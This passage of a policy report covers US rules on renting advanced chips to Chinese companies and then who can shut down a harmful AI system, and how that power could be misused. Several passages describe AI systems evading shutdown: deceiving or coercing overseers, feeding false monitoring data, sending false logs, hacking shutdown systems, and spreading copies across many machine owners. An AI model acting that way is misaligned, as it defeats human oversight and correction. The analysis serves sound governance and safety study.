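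BIS added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. The requirement applies whatever the chips' use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, in which case the supplier sends BIS a monthly report instead. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, but the 2023 rules already covered that country.

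The data-centre requirement has an exception for "commercial recommender systems". These only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, as does the software that picks the next video on a social media app. A system that generates new content does not qualify, and the supplier must file a report to use the exception.

This distinction is hard to check from outside, because the same chips can run either kind of system. Developers also have to train recommender systems, so a classifier that distinguishes training from inference would not show whether the exception applies. A data centre operator could ask its tenant for a written promise, but it normally cannot inspect the tenant's code.

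### One data centre in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre in the state of Johor with 4,000 H100s. Since June 2026 it has rented 1,000 of them to a company registered in Singapore, whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing. The tenant uses them to run a chatbot. The operator now wants to buy 500 B200s from a server maker in Taiwan.

1. The tenant counts as a Chinese company because of its parent, despite its registration in Singapore.
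2. Its 1,000 chips come to 1,000 × 15,832 = 15.8 million TPP, which is above the trigger. A chatbot generates content, so the exception for recommender systems does not apply.
3. The service began before the rule took effect, so the operator has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence for it. If it carries on without one, it may "face future export restrictions".
4. The server maker needs a licence for the B200s on two grounds, because they are going to Malaysia and because the data centre already exceeds the trigger. If the operator had an American parent, only the Malaysian ground would disappear.
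5. The server maker asks about the operator's customers. If the operator replies that its contracts are confidential, the server maker has to assume the worst.

For the Malaysian requirement, BIS will consider the effect on US security and foreign policy, how well Malaysia's own export controls work, and how much Malaysia cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026). For the data-centre requirement, BIS will decide case by case, and the newsletter ChinaTalk points out that it has not named the factors it will consider. BIS is processing licences more slowly than before. Existing providers must obtain a licence within the 90 days, not just apply for one, so a slow answer could have the same effect as a refusal.

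The simplest way for the operator to avoid needing a licence to sell computing power to the tenant is to cut the tenant back to 757 chips, or 11.98 million TPP, and rent the other 243 to someone else. The operator could not then rent even one H100 to another Chinese company. The server maker would still need a licence to send the B200s to Malaysia.

BIS now maintains that the 2023 rules already required a licence for chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including when that company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's compute. The tenant in this example uses only a quarter, but if it had rented 2,100 of the 4,000 chips from the start, BIS might regard the original sale as a violation.

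### How much Chinese compute is at stake

ChinaTalk estimates that China rented abroad about a fifth of all its compute in November 2026, and a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models. That third is roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which implies a total of about 3.6 million, two-thirds of it inside China. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative. In April it had put the rented share of all Chinese compute at more than a third, so the estimates depend heavily on its modelling assumptions.

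About 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, so the biggest tenants should be easy for BIS to find. But ChinaTalk describes the tenants only as likely to be Chinese, and Epoch's data cover large sites, so rentals of a few hundred or a few thousand chips could easily be missing.

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how many months later Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. How much it stops depends on the share of rentals the rule covers, the share BIS approves anyway, and the share that continues illegally.

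A rough calculation shows how much the rule's effect depends on enforcement and evasion. Suppose the rule covers 95% of rented compute, BIS refuses 70% of the licences, and 30% of the refused compute reaches Chinese companies anyway. The rule then stops 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 47%, of rented compute, which means a delay of about five months. With the same legal coverage, if BIS refuses only 30% of the licences and half of the refused compute gets through, the rule stops 14% and the delay shrinks to about six weeks.

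ChinaTalk expects the gap between Chinese and American models to be narrower than the gap in compute, because Chinese developers can learn from published work, train on the output of American models or steal finished ones. But they would still need chips to run those models for many users, and the trigger is low enough to cover large inference clusters.

Some effects came before the rule. In early November Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent, after US officials expressed concern. ByteDance and Alibaba had asked to buy 1.12 million H200s, about as much compute as all Chinese companies rent abroad, for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

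### Megaspeed and the doubts about enforcement

The US Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. According to ChinaTalk, Megaspeed at one point planned to rent 68.4 MW of capacity in Malaysia. That would be enough for about 43,000 H100s, at 1.2 MW for every 758. Companies like Megaspeed are suspected of passing computing power on to Chinese users, but the allegations against Megaspeed remain unproven.

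The case shows why the new questions go two layers deep, since checking only the buyer of the chips would miss an intermediary. It also suggests that the questions may be a weak check, because the data centre answering them wants the chips and the supplier receiving the answers wants to sell them. A false but plausible answer raises no red flag. Nvidia's planned location checks will show whether the chips are still in Malaysia, but not who logs in to them, which is what the rule is about.

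Politics may matter as much as evidence. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reported that Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned days before the rule came out, amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed. A week after its release, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk also reports accusations that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled a crackdown on diverted chips.

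The Commerce Department now has to enforce a rule it did not write. In a press release, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which had directed the bureau to publish it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

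The exception for recommender systems also gives BIS a lot of discretion. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69% of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this company is probably ByteDance, which has an enormous recommender system and also develops advanced AI models. If BIS accepts broad claims that the company's chips serve its recommender system, much of the rented compute in Johor could stay where it is.

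### How US law reaches a building in Malaysia

A state can normally inspect and punish only within its own territory, and the United States has no general power over Malaysian companies. Its export controls still have effect abroad because they apply to the chips themselves, including chips shipped from the United States and, under the foreign direct product rule, many chips made abroad with American technology. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* extended these controls to advanced chips going anywhere in the world. The November rule abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept this extension, according to Morrison Foerster.

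The restrictions still apply after someone builds the chip into a server or resells it, so a Malaysian company can have obligations under US law for a machine it bought from a Taiwanese firm. BIS also treats switching a chip to a prohibited use as a "transfer", even if the chip has not moved.

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of this. The law lets BIS control exports of goods, software and technology, but renting out computing power is a service. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud services, which suggests it once thought it needed the extra powers. BIS now describes the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", because the licence still concerns the hardware.

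That defence works well for new shipments. Export rules have long restricted sales to buyers who will put a product to a forbidden use, and selling chips to a data centre that serves Chinese companies is a similar case. The defence is weaker for chips installed years ago, if the only change is that a new customer is using them. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licences for existing services would lift.

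BIS's reading of the 2023 rules is open to the same kind of objection. National Law Review mocks the claim that renting to China had been banned all along, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier arrangements "contestable". BIS advises companies that broke the older requirement to report themselves. An operator that relied on BIS's previous advice must now either report conduct it believed was legal or stay silent and risk an inquiry.

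Even if a court agreed with the critics, BIS could still put pressure on a foreign data centre by refusing it more chips or putting the company on the Entity List, which cuts it off from many American products. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. These threats work as long as buyers want American chips more than they want Chinese tenants. They would have little effect on a data centre that ran entirely on Chinese hardware.

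The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. Under the present text, a Chinese company that loses its 1,000 chips in Johor could rent the same number in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this point. Until then, the rule may be moving some Chinese customers to places where American authorities can watch them more easily. Its drafters did not intend this, but it might be useful to them.

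### Earlier American attempts

The US government had tried several other ways of overseeing compute since 2024.

| Measure | Who would have had to act | Where the duty began | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud identity checks, proposed in January 2024 | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Any foreign customer | Not adopted by March 2025 |
| Reports on large clusters, proposed in September 2024 | American owners of large clusters and developers of large models | 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster, 10²⁶ operations for a training run | President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025 |
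| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Exporters of advanced chips to almost any country | For many buyers, 26,900,000 TPP a year | BIS never enforced it, and rescinded it in November 2026 |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chip suppliers and data centres outside the United States | 12,000,000 TPP for covered companies | In force |

The 2024 proposals would have given the government information that it still does not receive systematically. The identity checks would have covered foreign customers of American providers, including the Chinese company that moves to Virginia. The cluster reports would have covered American developers, but only very large ones. The reporting threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 50,500 H100s at their 8-bit speed, 67 times as many chips as the November trigger.

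The AI Diffusion Rule was more ambitious. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for 18 allies and a cap on chips for many other countries (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). A buyer could have received about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The rule would also have controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' parameters. American industry and several allies protested, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

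A cap on chips restricts how much compute a country can build up, whoever uses it, and requires no information about tenants. The November rule lets a friendly country build as much as BIS will license, but depends on knowing who the tenants are. It is easier on countries such as Poland and Switzerland, which would have faced a cap under the AI Diffusion Rule, but harder on every data centre with Chinese customers.

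BIS had already attached a condition about remote users to one kind of sale. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allowed exports of chips such as the H200 to China case by case. It makes the buyer responsible for rigorous customer checks that keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese company could therefore seek H200s for a data centre at home while BIS was deciding whether it could keep renting the same chips in Malaysia.

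Congress has been slower. The Remote Access Security Act, which would settle the argument about BIS's authority over cloud services, had some support from both parties but had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for exported chips, was still a proposal when the chip industry objected to it in March. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

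### What the EU and China require

The EU places its AI duties mainly on those who develop or use AI, not on those who rent out chips. The AI Act reaches foreign developers by attaching duties to the sale of their models in the EU, much as US export law attaches duties to chips. Under the EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, cloud and data-centre companies must manage security risks and give the authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. They could have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but not that a customer is training a very large model. The EU's energy reports, described earlier, do not cover customers either.

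Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required companies that provide network access and certain other online services to verify their users' real identities. It also requires network operators to help the police and security agencies. These duties apply regardless of the amount of compute, with no threshold like the 12,000,000 TPP trigger. They give the Chinese state good access to information about users of Chinese networks, but they were written to control what people do online. A Chinese company that rents chips in Johor does so under Malaysian and American rules.

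### A rule about companies, not agents

The American rule depends on which company rents the chips, and a supplier does not have to ask whether a person or an AI agent placed the order. If an agent spent an American firm's money renting 2,000 H100s in Malaysia, the data centre's operator would have no new reason to apply for a licence, as long as none of the agent's work was for a covered company. An agent working for a Chinese firm on a single eight-chip server would use about 1% of the computing power that triggers the licence requirement.

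A company with no members, of the kind Bayern describes, fits the rule badly because it has no ultimate parent and its headquarters might be only a registered address in an American state. If it rented several thousand chips, a chip supplier would ask the data centre whether anyone in China controlled this tenant, and the data centre might be unable to answer. BIS would then presume a prohibited use. The rule could therefore delay the data centre's next delivery of chips because of a tenant run by software, although its drafters were thinking only of tenants controlled from China.

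## Who can cut off compute, and how that power could be misused

Delaying a data centre's next delivery of chips does nothing to the chips already running there. To stop an AI system that is causing harm now, someone has to switch off its machines or cut its access to them. That works only if four conditions hold:

1. Someone has identified the machines the system runs on.
2. Someone has authority over those machines.
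3. They act before the harm is done.
4. No working copy runs elsewhere.

In July 2026, Hugging Face met these conditions only for its own servers. It had no authority over OpenAI's machines, where the agents' models ran.

A capable AI system could also undermine several conditions for a successful shutdown at once. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) warns that it might deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, feed them false monitoring data, or break into the computers that would carry out the order. Multiplying the probabilities of these failures as if they were independent would therefore understate the risk. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, it recommends investing now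 in limiting what an AI system could attack, because attempts to stop the system later would fail.

### Who can act, and how fast

The times in the table are rough estimates and start when the party decides to act.

| Who | What they can stop | How fast | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its model, wherever it controls access | Minutes to hours | Copies on other people's hardware |
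| Compute provider | A customer's account and rented machines | Minutes | Machines at other providers |
| Colocation operator | Power and network links to a customer's servers | Minutes to hours | Servers at other sites |
| Chip supplier | New chips, repairs and updates | Months before it hurts | Chips already installed |
| Court or regulator | Whatever the others can stop, within its jurisdiction | Hours to months | Machines abroad or at unknown sites |

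The developer of a closed model is usually in the best position to stop it, since customers reach the model only through services the developer can switch off. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI wants to build "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automation would have helped in July, when staff saw warnings and let the tests continue. But it could also shut down harmless work if the monitoring were wrong.

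A compute provider can suspend a customer who breaks its terms of service, but it has to learn of the breach first. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft had already carried out one review, which found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, and it now ordered a second. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's data, because of the company's privacy commitments. They found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including that the Israeli defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services.

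On 25 September, seven weeks after the first article, Microsoft's president Brad Smith announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Microsoft had known how much storage its customer was using, but journalists had to find out from other sources what was stored there. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands in August, so the fourth condition had failed before Microsoft acted. Microsoft's other business with the Israeli military continued.

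Providers also suspend customers by mistake. Railway, which hosts other companies' software, blamed a major outage on Google Cloud "incorrectly placing our account in a suspended status" (Hale, 2026, *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*).

A colocation operator may be the last private firm able to cut off a harmful AI agent. Colgan and colleagues imagine a developer that licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data centre. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates credentials that nobody has a full list of, and sends the firm false logs. The operator could disconnect the servers, but it might be unwilling or hard to reach, and getting a court order takes time.

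Cutting off electricity is a weak fallback. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which back-up power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut a rogue system's power quickly. Texas can require large new sites to reduce their demand, but only when electricity is short.

A chip supplier has even less control over machines already running, because today's chips do not need a licence that expires. It can refuse to supply new chips or make repairs, which could disrupt a firm's plans for the next year but would not quickly stop an active agent.

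Courts and regulators don't own the machines, so they have to work through someone who does. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what officials need to establish before ordering a stop: where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. The measure might be blocking a single internet address or shutting down an entire data centre. If officials don't know which machines are involved, they may have to choose between doing nothing and cutting off many innocent users.

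### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government has shown that it can cut off access to AI models quickly when the developer controls access and obeys. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from two models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate American users from others, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains, so it disabled both models for everyone.

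The Commerce Department issued the order in a private letter that gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company objected that the technique had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find, and that the same standard would halt almost all new releases by leading developers. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), Amazon had tipped off the officials.

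The department eased the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future ones. The order also affected OpenAI, which had not received it but limited the release of GPT-5.6 during the dispute at the government's request.

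The government never published its evidence, so it is hard to judge whether the stop was justified. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### California's shutdown proposals

Two years earlier, California came close to legally requiring developers to be able to shut down their models. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power to train. Developers would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping training and every copy under their control. The requirement would not have applied to copies that other people had downloaded, because the bill covered only models that developers "directly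 control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have required anyone running a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,500 H100s, to assess whether a prospective customer intended to train a covered model, and to record the customer's identity and means of payment. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that operators would also have needed to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using for such training. Operators could then have stopped the training if a developer had refused to use its own shutdown capability.

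Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting to which models it covered. In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned of "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. These are good arguments against relying on size alone, but weaker ones against requiring a shutdown function for the largest models, since a state could do that while writing other rules for small ones.

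Newsom returned to the idea in September 2026, when he gave a panel until 16 November to recommend changes to the law (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). The resulting proposal, described in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and would let state officials order a shutdown if a company refused to act. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which would help with the third condition. The legislature has not yet voted on the proposal.

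The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill from July 2026, would require developers to build shutdown mechanisms and let the Department of Homeland Security order their use. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) described it as stalled in September. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a similar bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals settle who should decide on a stop but leave open how to carry it out.

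### Markets that pool many owners' machines

All these proposals assume that a few firms control the machines. Some markets instead combine spare chips from many owners. On Vast.ai, owners list their machines and customers choose among them, but one company runs the marketplace and can cut a customer off from every listed machine by closing their account. On Akash Network, owners bid for jobs and a blockchain records the leases, so there is no single company managing accounts that a regulator could contact.

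Each owner can still stop the job on their own machine. Suppose an agent has copies with 20 owners, and each owner has a 90% chance of complying with a request within a day. If their responses are independent, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. One remaining copy may be enough to keep the agent running if it can start others faster than anyone removes them.

Such markets are better suited to agents than to large training runs, though an agent would have to trust strangers with its files and wallet keys. A regulator might have more success approaching the websites where customers find these markets, or the exchanges where owners convert their earnings to ordinary money.

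### How firms and governments could misuse the power

Machines that nobody can easily cut off also protect people who deserve protection, because a government that lacks the power to silence a critic can pressure a private firm that has it. In December 2010, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret US diplomatic cables, a day after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff had asked the company about it. No court had ruled on the matter. Amazon said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service and denied that the inquiry was the reason.

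Firms can also use access against competitors. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with a few days' notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. A supplier has no general duty to help a rival, but the episode shows how vulnerable a company is when it builds on someone else's model. Amazon's tip in June 2026 is a less clear case, because Amazon sells its own models but is also a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers, so it stood to lose from the shutdown too.

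Chip suppliers could also influence who gets compute. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* covers a claim that Nvidia had told cloud providers they could lease its GPUs only to customers Nvidia approved. A supplier could use such a rule to keep chips away from smugglers, or from anyone developing a competing chip. Five companies control most of the world's AI compute, so a customer that several of them refused would have few alternatives.

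Whole countries are also exposed to cutoffs. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it, though India had not. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Mondaq's article concludes that Britain is exposed too, because the June order cut British users off from Mythos and Fable without warning.

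A shutdown power could also be used against a company because of an unrelated dispute. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company and the Pentagon failed to agree on a contract. Anthropic sued, and Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive. Nothing published shows that this dispute influenced the June order, but officials could more easily dispel that suspicion if they had to publish their reasons.

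### Safeguards and their record elsewhere

The most familiar safeguard is to require a judge's approval. US agents generally need a warrant to seize a website's domain name, but the judge may hear only the government's side. In November 2010, agents seized the domain name of Dajaz1, a hip-hop blog, over alleged copyright infringement. They returned it more than a year later without charging anyone. Owners therefore also need a chance to reply soon after a seizure.

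Aviation has a better model for emergencies. The US Federal Aviation Administration can suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately. The holder has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there was an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. California's proposal has a similar structure but no such published deadlines. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order would take effect immediately, pending court review, and developers could seek a temporary injunction. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards.

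Another proposal is to split the power between several key holders, so that none of them can act alone. The internet's naming system has used this method since 2010. At least three of seven trusted people have to attend a ceremony at a secure site to use the master key that vouches for internet addresses. In February 2020 a jammed safe lock delayed a scheduled ceremony for several days. The delay did no harm, but one that long would defeat an emergency stop. One compromise would let a single authority pause a system for a day and require several to agree before extending the pause.

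Expiry dates have worked in finance, where the SEC can suspend trading in a security for up to ten business days and must then let the suspension lapse or justify a new one. Public logs also have a good record. Since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has rejected new website certificates that are missing from public logs, which helps site owners spot forgeries, though logs can't prevent abuse. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires private hosting companies to give reasons when they suspend a customer over illegal content or a breach of their terms.

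A second government can also act as a check. A March order from the California Governor's Office (2026) directs the state's information security chief to review new federal designations of companies as supply-chain risks. If he finds one improper, state departments receive guidance on how to keep buying from the company. The order protects a firm's sales to California, but it could not have restored access to Fable 5.

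### Challenges in court

Ghaffary and Eastland report that the June order raised doubts about whether export controls can regulate access to a model. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court ruled on the question. Colgan and colleagues expect further uncertainty if officials try to cut a system's network links, because the existing legal powers are ill-suited, untested, or both.

Companies would also have constitutional arguments. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the government had to show a Chinese-owned company the unclassified evidence against it, and let it respond, before forcing it to give up wind farms near a US Navy site. A developer that received a letter without reasons could rely on that ruling, though courts let the government act faster in an emergency. It could also cite decisions from the 1990s and 2000 that treat computer code as speech.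 That argument seems stronger against a ban on publishing a model than against an order to stop a running agent from breaking into hospital computers.

A state shutdown order would also be harder to enforce if the servers were outside the state. California could direct a company based in San Francisco to act, but it has much less power over a colocation operator in Texas.

### A treaty to halt the largest training runs

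The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most far-reaching plan, a draft treaty, in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Members could go as far as destroying the AI hardware of a country that refused to stop.

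The limit on chips follows from the limit on training. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas the 758-chip cluster would take 39 days.

The draft treaty rests on the belief that current development will probably end in disaster. Barnett and Scher (2025), two of the institute's researchers, count human extinction among the likely outcomes in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. People who share that view can easily accept the burden of monitoring every small cluster, but those who think the danger is modest or distant would see the treaty as giving up large benefits and risking a war over data centres.

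Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, criticised a related call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until it was safe. He argued that nobody could prove its safety without building it, so governments would end up building it themselves and hold a dangerous amount of power. The draft treaty partly addresses this concern by binding governments as well as companies. But whoever ran the monitored facilities could still decide which universities, companies and countries kept their chips running. Barnett and Scher themselves count authoritarian lock-in among the main risks of AI.

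The treaty's drafters concede that the political will for it does not exist. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a milder proposal in September 2026, calling for leading developers to slow down together, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor David Sacks were among those who opposed it.
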